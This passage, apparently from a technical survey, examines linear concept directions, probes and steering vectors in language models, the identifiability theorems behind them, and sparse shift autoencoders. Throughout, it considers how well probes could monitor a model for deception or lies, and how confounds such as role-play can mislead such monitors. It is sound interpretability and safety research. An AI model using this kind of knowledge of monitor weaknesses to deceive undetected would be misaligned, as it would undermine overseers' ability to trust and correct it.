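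Granting the step, take two texts that differ only in a yes-or-no concept. The text $x_1$ has it and $x_0$ does not, and each leaves a probability $q$ for the wrong answer. From $x_0$ to $x_1$, the log-probability of "yes" rises by about $|\log q|$ and that of "no" falls by the same amount. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the vectors through which these log-probabilities enter the activation, then

$$h(x_1)-h(x_0) \approx |\log q|\,(a_1-a_0).$$

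The difference always lies along $v = a_1-a_0$, whatever the other concepts are. That is the concept direction.

Adding $\alpha$ times this difference to an activation shifts the concept's log-odds by $2\alpha|\log q|$. With $q=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, the shift is about 9.2, which raises the concept's probability from 1% to 99%. At $\alpha=0.5$ the odds are even, but the log-probabilities correspond to about 10% each for "yes" and "no". These don't sum to 1, so the steered activation is already outside the set that the theorem describes.

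A linear probe should recover the log-odds from the activation. Its reading vector $w$ must therefore have a fixed product with its own concept direction, which scaling can set to 1, and a product of 0 with the others. If the rows of $W$ are the reading vectors and the columns of $V$ are the concept directions, the ideal is $WV = I$, the identity matrix. (When concepts outnumber dimensions, no set of reading vectors can achieve this exactly.)

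The theorem does not give a method for finding $V$. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) restate the result with one set of log-probabilities per concept and try to undo the mixing without labels. They call the problem ill-posed because many decompositions produce the same activations, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any given text.

### A good probe can be a bad steering vector

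As with cat and happy, a perfect probe can disturb a second concept when used for steering. To see how much of the damage rescaling can undo, suppose two concepts have the directions $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Both have length 1, and they are about 53 degrees apart. The reading vector for the first concept must give 1 on $v_1$ and 0 on $v_2$, so it is $w_1=(1,-0.75)$. For the second concept it is $w_2=(0,1.25)$. The two reading vectors also measure what happens when something is added to an activation:

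| Vector added | Change in first concept | Change in second concept |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = (1, 0)$ | +1 | 0 |
| $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| $0.64\,w_1 = (0.64, -0.48)$ | +1 | −0.60 |

Steering with the perfect probe lowers the second concept by about 0.94. Rescaling the vector to raise the first concept by exactly 1 still lowers the second by 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the side effect disappears only when the directions are perpendicular.

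The reverse mistake, using $v_1$ as a probe, is just as easy to make. It gives a score of 0.6 to a text that contains only the second concept. If the concepts were deception and role-play, $v_1$ would be the right vector for steering deception, but as a probe it would raise false alarms on role-play. Subtracting $w_1$ to suppress deception would increase role-play.

In practice, the method often determines which vector is estimated. The difference of means estimates the concept direction if the two examples in each pair differ in only that concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two classes. That direction is therefore an estimate of the reading vector.

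*The Information Geometry of Softmax* describes adding a probe's weights to an activation as a type mismatch and proposes a repair, dual steering. At each small step it solves

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u\mid x)\,\Delta h = s\,w$$

for the change in activation $\Delta h$. Here $s$ is the step size and $\operatorname{Cov}(u\mid x)$ is the covariance of the unembeddings, weighted by the model's current next-token probabilities. The causal inner product converts reading vectors in a similar way but uses one covariance for every text. The paper proves that, of all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in KL divergence.

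In one test on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the text ended in "to build and" and the aim was to put the next verb in the third person. Simply adding the probe shifted a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding a difference of mean activations instead often worked well, as expected if that vector is closer to the concept direction. However, the guarantee depends on a perfect probe, and the tests on language models covered only the last layer.

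Real vectors can have many more side effects than the two-concept example suggests. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used the same vectors to read and steer mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. On unrelated prompts, a moderate push moved the intended concept's score in the right direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller. On texts about a narrower concept, steering with its parent concept's vector moved many other concepts' scores more than the parent's; ranked by size of change, the parent's median position was 17th to 48th out of 136. With a strong enough push, even subtracting the parent's vector raised the parent's score.

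### The test on 27 concepts

Liu and colleagues could not test the theorem directly, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind real text. Instead, they tested whether $WV \approx I$, using word pairs that Park and colleagues had compiled for 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed a difference of activations, trained a logistic classifier, and scaled both vectors to the same length. They then took the dot product of every classifier with every difference. The resulting matrix was close to the identity in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. The result held when they used half the word pairs for the differences and the other half for the classifiers. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels provided a chance baseline.

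This is good evidence that concept directions and probes match for the concepts tested, but none of the 27 concepts is about honesty or harm. Seventeen are changes in word form, such as accept/accepts, agree/agreement or album/albums. Four are translations between languages, and the other six include male/female, country/capital and thing/colour.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 also changes what the result means. In the two-concept example, the product of $w_1$ and $v_1$ is 1 before scaling and 0.8 after. A scaled product very close to the identity would therefore mean that the 27 directions are nearly perpendicular, which the theorem does not predict. They could be nearly perpendicular because many of these particular concepts have little to do with each other.

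Liu and colleagues later added eight noisier concepts on Pythia models, including truth and falsity (authentic/fake) and toxicity (dangerous/harmless), and found the same pattern. This is a small step towards safety-relevant concepts, since a model can distinguish the words "authentic" and "fake" without being able to distinguish true statements from false ones.

They also tried to check near-invertibility. They normalised the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to 1, treated them as a probability distribution, and measured the probability outside the largest entry. Even among the 5% of inputs with the lowest values, this stand-in for $\epsilon$ reached 0.7473, far from 0. The measure may overstate $\epsilon$ because the 27 concepts can occur together. A text that certainly has four of them, for example, would score 0.75. Even so, the measure can't support the theorem. The estimated remainders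 were below 0.09 mainly because $|\log 0.7473|$ is only 0.29. With the same TV distances and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the largest remainder would be about 1.35.

The scaled products also did not test whether activations follow log-probabilities. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that, in transformers trained on a simple artificial process, a linear map of the final activations recovered the probabilities of the process's hidden states, not their logarithms. Probabilities and log-probabilities are hard to distinguish in the middle range but diverge near 0 and 1. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found a direction, just after an attention block, that indicated which way the evidence pointed but not how many pieces of evidence there were. A log-probability should keep growing as independent evidence accumulates.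 Both results are reasons not to treat a position along a concept direction as a calibrated log-probability, though neither refutes a theorem about the last layer of an ideal model.

### Linearity from gradient descent

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) propose that the way a model learns also matters. In their simplified setting, every concept is either on or off, and each token corresponds to exactly one combination of these values. A text determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

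Suppose a model has learned the same odds of male to female for every text that leaves gender open. Then $u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})$ and $u(\text{woman})-u(\text{man})$ have the same dot product with the activation of every such text. The two vectors can differ only in directions where those activations have no component, so they are parallel apart from those directions. The assumption holds if gender is independent of all other concepts, but this is unrealistic for real text, where the odds after "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" are quite different.

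Their main contribution deals with texts that do settle the concept. If a text rules out male words, the ideal probability of "king" is zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Let $\Delta = u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})$, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the activations for texts that settle gender as female and male. The part of the training problem that Jiang and colleagues analyse has the loss

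$$\exp(-\Delta\cdot h_1)+\exp(\Delta\cdot h_0).$$

Many different vectors $\Delta$ can make this loss arbitrarily small. Gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Here it drives $\Delta$ towards the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $h_1$ and $h_0$, so the difference between "woman" and "man" comes to point in that direction too.

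If training updates the activations too, starting from a suitable point, $h_1-h_0$ also lines up with $\Delta$. The unembedding difference acts as a reading vector and the activation difference as a concept direction, so one vector would then serve as both. Jiang and colleagues also prove that unrelated concepts become perpendicular, given this alignment and the right log-odds. Gradient descent may therefore explain why trained models have a tidier geometry than output diversity requires.

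In simulations with three to seven concepts, the cosine similarity between activation and unembedding differences for the same concept averaged 0.973 to 0.990. In Llama-2-7B, the activation difference between French and Spanish sentences matched the corresponding unembedding difference better than it matched unrelated ones, but the cosine similarities stayed below 0.4. Jiang and colleagues read this partial alignment as strong support, but it also shows how far the model is from the ideal in which reading and steering vectors coincide.

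Other theoretical work also traces the implicit bias to impossible tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises results for simplified models in which separating tokens that can follow a text from tokens that cannot comes to dominate training. This source of linearity probably contributes less for deception than for gender or language, which rule out many words, because a liar can use nearly any word an honest speaker can.

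### A lie or an honest error

Someone who writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may be lying or may simply be wrong. If 30% of the people who write it in a given context are lying, even an ideal reader can only assign a 30% probability to a lie, so near-invertibility fails. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues states the condition in terms of entropy, requiring that the average uncertainty about all concepts given the text approach zero. Uncertainty about all the concepts together is at least as large as uncertainty about any one of them, so a single concept that the text leaves uncertain breaks the condition for the whole list. Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that a speaker's intent may not show in the text.

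The model may still have a direction for deception despite this failure, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if it does, activations depend only on the text so far, so a liar and a mistaken person who produce identical text also produce identical activations at every layer, and no probe can tell them apart. At best, a probe can estimate how likely a lie is.

Monitoring a model for its own lies is somewhat different, because the text then includes the model's instructions and any reasoning it has written, which may show whether it is lying. The model's knowledge is also a property of its weights, so the same false sentence could be an error for one model and a lie for another. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that kind of knowledge, since the theorem's concepts are causes of the training text.

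Even when a model tracks the probabilities well, knowledge and intent may not have separate directions. Suppose half of all speakers know that the capital is Canberra and half believe it is Sydney. Half of each group answer honestly, and the others name the city they believe to be wrong. Of the speakers who say "Sydney", half are then informed liars and half are honest but mistaken. Such a speaker has a 50% chance of knowing the answer and a 50% chance of intending to mislead, but two separate estimates of 50% don't capture the fact that the speakers who know the answer are the same ones who intend to mislead.

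Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers learn factored representations* that separate subspaces preserve all the predictive information if the hidden factors are independent given the tokens, and lose some of it otherwise. They trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. Tracking all the joint probabilities would have taken 242 dimensions, but when the processes were independent, the models used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. When the processes were linked, the models still started with separate subspaces, even though this made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions later. A language model could plausibly also begin with separate estimates of ignorance and bad intent, although these experiments used only artificial sequences.

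Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models learn a direction for truth because false statements cluster, which makes tracking truth useful for prediction. In a corpus of news articles, 2.09% of the event mentions with a definite label were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The researchers trained a small transformer on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. When the data contained no false sequences, the separation never appeared in that model.

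Llama-3-8B behaved consistently with this explanation. Putting two false sentences before a factual prompt, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. But the hidden variable in this explanation is whether a statement is false, which doesn't distinguish a lie from an error. A separate direction for lying helps a model only if lies and errors are followed by different text, as they might be when a mistaken speaker accepts a correction and a liar does not.

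## Separating one concept from others: what the data must contain

Even if a model has one direction for lying and another for honest error, linear identifiability is not enough to find either, because it can leave them mixed with each other and with other concepts.

Take three concepts: whether a text contains a false statement, whether its content is harmful, and whether it is role-play. Put their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, and let the list $c$ hold the strength of each concept in the text. Ignoring everything else about the text, the activation is $h = Vc$. Linear identifiability yields $\hat V = VR$, where $R$ is invertible but unknown. Joshi and colleagues work out what happens when someone steers with the $k$-th learned vector. If $e_k$ is the list with a 1 in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere, then

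$$h + \hat V e_k = V(c + R\,e_k).$$

The concepts change by the $k$-th column of $R$. If that column is $(1, -0.5, 2)$, a vector labelled "false statement" also makes the text half a unit less harmful and two units more like role-play.

Since $Vc = (VR)(R^{-1}c)$, the mixed vectors reproduce every activation as exactly as the true ones do, so the quality of the fit can't reveal the mixing. A researcher could work out $R$ given, for every concept, pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. For deception, even one such pair is hard to write. Researchers have tried to do without these pairs by filtering datasets or by comparing texts that differ in several ways at once.

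### Datasets that select for concepts

Rajendran and colleagues start with a large base collection and filter it. To gather data on harmful content, for instance, a researcher keeps the texts that look harmful and discards most of the rest. In their model, each text comes from a hidden vector $z$ through an unknown function. The function can be highly nonlinear, so long as it is differentiable and never turns two vectors into the same text. Concept $i$ has a reading vector $w_i$ and a score $s_i = w_i\cdot z$. If dataset $e$ selects for the concepts in the set $S_e$, its density is

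$$p_e(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{i\in S_e}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_i-b_{ei})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of the base collection and $b_{ei}$ is the target level. A text is most likely to survive the filter when its score is close to the target, and $\sigma^2$ allows for imprecise filtering. A dataset that does not select for role-play can still contain plenty of it, because nobody has filtered it out.

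Two matrices summarise the datasets, with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each concept. The entry $M_{ei}$ is $1/\sigma^2$ if dataset $e$ selects for concept $i$ and 0 otherwise. The entry $B_{ei}$ is $b_{ei}/\sigma^2$ in the same places and 0 elsewhere. Environment diversity consists of two conditions on $n$ concepts:

1. $M$ has rank $n$, and there are weights $t$, one per dataset, such that $t^\top M = 0$ while no entry of $t^\top B$ is 0.
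2. For every ordered pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, some dataset selects for $i$ but not for $j$.

Under these conditions, and if the reading vectors are linearly independent, the datasets determine every concept's score on every text, up to a rescaling and a constant. They also determine the sets $S_e$, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which dataset selects for which concepts. They don't determine the concepts' names, so someone still has to work out which concept each score measures.

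The first condition requires at least $n+1$ filtered datasets, or $n+2$ datasets including the base. That number is usually enough, since Rajendran and colleagues prove that the condition holds with probability one if any $n$ rows of $M$ are linearly independent and the target levels are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

Earlier proofs came from nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from data that mix them in an unknown way. Adapted to this setting, the older argument requires $M$ and $B$, placed side by side, to have rank $2n$, and therefore needs $2n+1$ datasets. Three concepts take five datasets under the new theorem and seven under the old one, and a hundred concepts take 102 instead of 201. Recovering the whole hidden vector $z$ takes many more datasets, usually about 1,000 if $z$ has 1,000 dimensions, whereas isolating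 five concepts takes seven.

The newer result needs fewer datasets than the older one because datasets can overlap, with each selecting for several concepts. If only one dataset selects for a concept, that dataset's weight in $t$ must be zero to satisfy $t^\top M=0$, which makes the concept's entry in $t^\top B$ zero too. Every concept must therefore appear in at least two filtered datasets, with different target levels. For example, selecting for true statements in one dataset and false ones in another would count as two levels of the same concept. If each dataset selects for only one concept, $n$ concepts require $2n$ filtered datasets plus the base, which is no fewer than the older result needs.

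### Three concepts and five datasets

The three concepts from the start of this section show how overlapping datasets can do the job. Set $\sigma^2=1$ and take the following target levels, where a dash means that the dataset does not select for the concept:

| Dataset | False statement | Harmful content | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
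| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The matrices for the four filtered datasets are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three rows of $M$ are linearly independent, so its rank is 3. The weights $t=(1,1,1,-2)$ give $t^\top M=(0,0,0)$ and $t^\top B=(-2,-2,-2)$, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition also holds because the datasets cover all six ordered pairs: dataset 1 selects for false statements and harmful content without role-play, dataset 2 for harmful content and role-play without false statements, and dataset 3 for false statements and role-play without harmful content. The theorem therefore applies, and the data determine all three scores even though no dataset selects for one concept alone.

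The proof works by comparing each filtered dataset with the base:

$$\ln\frac{p(z)}{p_e(z)} = \frac12\sum_{i\in S_e}(s_i-b_{ei})^2+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the base density, so role-play and false statements can be strongly correlated in the base collection without harming the result, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

Dataset 2 can be used to isolate false statements because it does not select for or against them. The texts it over-represents most, relative to the base, all score exactly 1 for both harmful content and role-play, so false statements are the only one of the three concepts that still varies among them. The second condition guarantees that this method works for every concept, because it requires the datasets that do not select for or against a given concept to select, between them, for all the others.

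The first condition makes it possible to distinguish high scores from low ones. If every target level were 1, the log-ratios would depend only on $(s_i-1)^2$, so every dataset would over-represent a text with a score of 0 exactly as much as a text with a score of 2. Raising the levels in dataset 4 removes this symmetry. Adding the first three log-ratios and subtracting twice the fourth cancels all the squares and leaves $2(s_1+s_2+s_3)$ plus a constant, which increases with every score.

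### When role-play accompanies every false statement

Now suppose the researcher collects false statements only by asking people or models to play a character. Dataset 1 then also selects for role-play at level 1, so the first row of each matrix becomes $(1,1,1)$. The rank of $M$ is still 3, and the weights $t=(1,0,0,-1)$ give $t^\top M=(0,0,0)$ and $t^\top B=(-1,-1,-1)$, so the first condition still holds.

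The second condition fails because no dataset selects for false statements without role-play. Dataset 2 selects for role-play without false statements, but the condition requires that each concept in every pair be selected for without the other. There is also no dataset that selects for harmful content without role-play. Adding a dataset of harmful text alone would fix this, but false statements would still not be selected for without role-play.

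The guarantee no longer holds, although in this idealised model the data still contain the information needed to isolate false statements. Subtracting the log-ratio of dataset 2 from that of dataset 1 leaves a term that depends only on false statements. This works because both datasets filter for harmful content and role-play at the same level and with the same precision. People who collect real data can rarely be sure of that, so it is safer to collect false statements outside role-play.

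### What the theorem gives, and how it did on synthetic data

The theorem determines scores, so it identifies reading vectors but not concept directions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors that raise the first concept's score by 1 and leave the other two unchanged form a space of 4,093 dimensions. These vectors differ in their effects on everything that nobody selected for. A safety team with five well-chosen datasets could therefore build a clean monitor for false statements and still not know which vector to add to steer the model.

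Rajendran and colleagues tested recovery on data with known hidden vectors, which they drew from a mixture of Gaussians and passed through a linear map or a small neural network. They trained classifiers to tell each filtered dataset from the base dataset and gave the last layer the same quadratic form as the log-ratio. The usual score for such tests is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between learned dimensions and true concepts when they are paired one to one to make that average as high as possible. A related score, $R^2$, measures how well a linear combination of all the learned dimensions predicts each concept. If two true concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a method learns their sum and difference instead, $R^2$ is a perfect 1 but the MCC is only 0.71.

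With two concepts, the MCC was 0.98 for the linear map and 0.96 for the network. With three or four concepts, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, while $R^2$ never fell below 0.94. So some mixing probably remained even when linear recovery was nearly complete. From the description of the set-up, each of the $n+1$ filtered datasets appears to have selected for one concept. If so, the tests did not meet the first diversity condition, and the overlapping case remains untested.

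Their language model experiment covered only truthfulness, so it could not test separating one concept from others. For that, they relied on the argument that averaging over varied contrast pairs cancels out the other concepts.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues aim to find the concept directions themselves. They take pairs of texts $(x,\tilde x)$ and compute the shift $\delta = h(\tilde x)-h(x)$. For example, the product descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The shared concepts cancel out of the shift, so the method only has to deal with the concepts that change, and it needs no labels identifying them.

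The sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder $r$, which turns each shift into a short list of concept changes, and a decoder $q$, which turns the list back into a shift. Both are linear apart from a constant. Training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\;\mathbb E\,\lVert\delta-q(r(\delta))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_0\le\beta,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. The decoder must rebuild the shifts accurately while using no more than $\beta$ concept changes per pair on average. An ordinary sparse autoencoder does something similar with single activations.

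The theorem assumes that the activations are a linear function of the concepts. Let $K$ be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. Their directions must be linearly independent, so $K$ cannot have more members than the activation has dimensions. The concept changes must also span all the dimensions of $K$. Without the limit $\beta$, these assumptions are enough for linear identifiability, meaning that the decoder recovers the directions up to the unknown matrix $R$.

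Getting from there to single concepts takes shift diversity. Let $\mathcal S$ be the collection of all sets of concepts that change together in some pair. For every concept $k$ in $K$,

$$\bigcup_{S\in\mathcal S,\;k\notin S} S \;=\; K\setminus\{k\}.$$

In words, among the pairs in which concept $k$ stays the same, every other concept must change at least once. This is stricter than requiring that no two concepts always change together, because it also rules out one concept changing only when another does. The condition has the same form as the second condition on filtered datasets, with changes in place of selection. Pairs that change $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ satisfy it, so the theorem can cover three concepts even if no pair changes only one.

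The method also assumes that the size of the changes varies continuously. If all these assumptions hold and $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes per pair, each column of the trained decoder is one concept's direction, up to scale. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each vector in turn and reading the model's output to identify its concept.

### Why sparsity separates the concepts

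The proof depends on the fact that mixing concepts makes the code less sparse. Suppose that a quarter of the pairs change only false statements, a quarter change only role-play, and half change both. Compare the correct pair of vectors with a mixed pair, in which the first vector stands for false statements and the second for false statements and role-play together. The table gives the number of vectors that each code uses to rebuild a shift:

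| What changes | Share of pairs | Correct code | Mixed code, sizes vary | Mixed code, all sizes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement only | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role-play only | 25% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

When the changes vary in size, the mixed code averages 1.75, which is above the limit of 1.5, so the constraint excludes it. The general proof shows that every form of mixing raises the average in the same way.

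The last column shows why the sizes must vary. If both concepts always change by one unit, a single mixed vector covers every pair that changes both. The mixed code then stays below the limit, and the autoencoder may learn "false statement in role-play" as a single concept. This matters for yes-or-no concepts because a change from true to false has no obvious size, and the theorem applies only if the corresponding steps in activation space differ in length.

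Shift diversity fails in an instructive way when role-play accompanies every false statement. Some pairs now change both concepts, others change only role-play, and none changes only false statements. Write $v_F$ and $v_R$ for the two directions, and $F$ and $R$ for the amounts by which the concepts change. For any number $\kappa$,

$$F v_F + R v_R = F\,(v_F+\kappa v_R) + (R-\kappa F)\,v_R.$$

Like the correct code, the code on the right uses two vectors when both concepts change and one when only role-play changes. Sparsity therefore gives no reason to prefer $\kappa=0$, and the learned vector for false statements can contain any amount of role-play, although the learned vector for role-play contains only role-play.

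For monitoring, the error affects role-play instead of false statements. The encoder's entry for false statements is still $F$, but its entry for role-play is $R-\kappa F$. The same flawed data could therefore give a researcher a correct reading vector for false statements but a steering vector for them that also changes role-play.

### Scores on known concepts

On purely synthetic shifts, the method performs almost exactly as the theorem predicts. Joshi and colleagues generated datasets with 3, 4 and 10 concepts, in which up to 2, 3 and 7 concepts respectively changed at once. The sparse shift autoencoder reached MCC scores of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993. An autoencoder without the sparsity constraint, which should recover the concepts only up to a linear map, scored 0.873, 0.835 and 0.769.

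They then studied the final activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Their baselines included GemmaScope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on a large corpus, and a linear probe trained with labels. The first four datasets consist of word pairs. The others are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; two sets of contrast pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal; and Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled by gender and profession.

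| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English/French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Male/female words | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Both of these | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

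The largest advantage is on the fourth row, which Joshi and colleagues designed as a test of correlated concepts. Half the pairs translate a word between English and French, and half between English and German. A probe for French could easily pick up "not English", which would explain its lower score, while the sparse shift autoencoder apparently kept the two languages apart. Each pair is supposed to change only one of them, so this is not a test of several simultaneous changes. (The printed examples also include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender and not in language. Clean lists of pairs are hard to make even for single words.)

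The result also depends on the model. With the much smaller Pythia-70M, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 on the same data, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a large corpus scored 0.70. The difference is well within the variation between training runs.

The labelled probe does best on the safety-related datasets, narrowly on TruthfulQA and by a wide margin on sycophancy and refusal. The unlabelled method leads GemmaScope on refusal by about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. On Pythia, it scores 0.43 at finding sycophancy, compared with 0.49 for the large sparse autoencoder and 0.98 for the probe.

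MCC measures agreement with a dataset's labels, so a probe that has learned a confound can score as well as one that has learned the concept. When concepts are correlated, MCC can be misleading even if the labels are correct. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives a formula for MCC when a method recovers one of three concepts perfectly but learns the sum of the other two in both remaining dimensions. The MCC is about 0.80 if those two concepts are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the learned dimensions are equally mixed in both cases. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about both MCC and $R^2$ for concepts that influence one another.

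Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), who include two of the sparse shift autoencoder's inventors, ran a larger comparison in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar, labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and gradually increased the correlation between positive sentiment and science. Linear probes scored best until the correlation reached 0.9, though their scores began to fall above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or nearly the best of the methods that don't use labels, and their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 1. They beat the publicly available sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M but not on Gemma-2-2B, where Joshi and colleagues had found the large advantage.

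The score stays level even at a correlation of 1, which is puzzling. Mueller and colleagues say that this matches the theory, but the theorem offers no guarantee for concepts that always change together. They also note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. Perhaps the pairs still contained some independent changes, or the score did not detect the mixing. Their advice to use a supervised method when the target concept is known in advance is less doubtful.

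### Steering with the recovered vectors

If a vector isolates one concept, it should work on texts unlike those it came from. Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and added it to the activations of words for household objects. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the activation of the French word. Vectors from sparse shift autoencoders transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This supports the link between isolating a concept and generalising, but the shift from occupations to household objects is small compared with the shift from a contrast pair to a model deceiving someone during a long task.

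They also steered generated text with a gender vector from Bias in Bios, adding it at the last layer of Gemma. At strength 1, all three continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced" contained female pronouns. GemmaScope's vector needed more strength to have a similar effect.

The printed outputs show some side effects. At strength 1, one continuation of "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" began "her research paper", which is feminine but ungrammatical. At strength 5, another switched to Japanese and began with the word for "she". The vector seems to have pushed the model towards female words whether or not they fitted. In more systematic tests, Mueller and colleagues found that steering with a single learned feature often changed several concepts, even though the features mostly responded to one concept each.

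### Where the assumptions are weakest

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites the sparse shift autoencoder as a method with a proper guarantee, and says the practical question is whether the assumptions behind such guarantees hold in deployment. The first of these assumptions is linearity. Joshi and colleagues assume it and run most of their experiments on the last layer, where it has the strongest theoretical support. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering was most accurate at the last layer and nearly as accurate around layers 13 to 15, so the method may also work in the middle of the network, though with weaker theoretical support.

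The limit on the number of concepts creates a trade-off between collecting pairs easily and keeping $K$ small. Joshi and colleagues say that pairs are easy to collect because one can draw any two texts from an existing collection. But two random Wikipedia sentences differ in topic, length, tense, names and much else, all of which then belongs to $K$. A few thousand such concepts would outnumber the dimensions of the activation, and the theorem would no longer apply. Carefully matched pairs keep $K$ small, but somebody has to match them, which brings back much of the supervision that the method was meant to avoid.

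Training also departs from the theorem in several places. The number of non-zero entries is hard to optimise, so training limits the sum of their absolute values instead. The true average number of changes is unknown, so the researchers chose $\beta$ and the learning rate for consistent results across repeated runs. Such consistency is reasonable evidence of a unique solution, but a method can also find the same confound in every run.

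The size of $K$ is also unknown. In the language-model experiments, the encoder had as many outputs as the activation had entries, although the theorem requires exactly one per varying concept. In a separate test, the correct number of outputs gave an MCC of 0.99 on the word pairs and 0.93 on TruthfulQA, while too many gave 0.70 to 0.76 on the word pairs and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Steering accuracy was nevertheless higher with too many outputs, even though higher MCC generally went with better steering. Joshi and colleagues accept that MCC alone is not enough to compare methods.

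For safety, the choice of datasets may matter more than the preceding points. TruthfulQA and the first two sets of word pairs each count as having one varying concept. With only one concept in $K$, shift diversity holds trivially, because there is nothing to separate. The sycophancy and refusal sets are also each labelled for a single behaviour. Their scores measure whether a method can find a labelled difference. A test of separation would need texts in which false statements, harmful content and role-play occur in many combinations, with labels for all three, to show whether a vector for one also changes the others.

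## Estimating a direction from contrast pairs: variety, balance and amount

Researchers usually build a steering vector by collecting contrast pairs for one concept and averaging the differences. This method needs no labels for other concepts and no special training. Rajendran and colleagues argue that it can still isolate the concept if the pairs are varied enough.

They developed the argument to explain inference-time intervention, a method that makes a model's answers more truthful by adding mean differences to the outputs of some attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens). For a true and a false answer to the same question, $\delta_i$ is the true answer's activation minus the false answer's. This difference contains the step from false to true, plus leftovers specific to the question. A pair about Australia's capital leaves some trace of Canberra and Sydney,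 and a pair about vaccines leaves some trace of medicine. Across many unrelated questions, the leftovers should point in many directions and cancel in the average, leaving the step from false to true, which is the same each time.

Rajendran and colleagues offer this argument only as a heuristic. They expect the leftovers from varied questions to be "essentially uncorrelated", but uncorrelated quantities can still share a nonzero average. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, its tosses are uncorrelated, but the share of heads stays near 80% over many tosses. So the argument works only if the leftovers also average to zero, which variety alone doesn't guarantee. In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter cancels if the true answer is (A) in half the pairs and (B) in the other half. But if true answers are longer than false ones on every topic, adding topics won't remove the difference in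 length.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which an age direction computed from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man" also changes gender. With more pairs of that kind, even with different clothes and backgrounds, the direction would presumably still change gender. The paper's remedy is to have a language model write balanced pairs.

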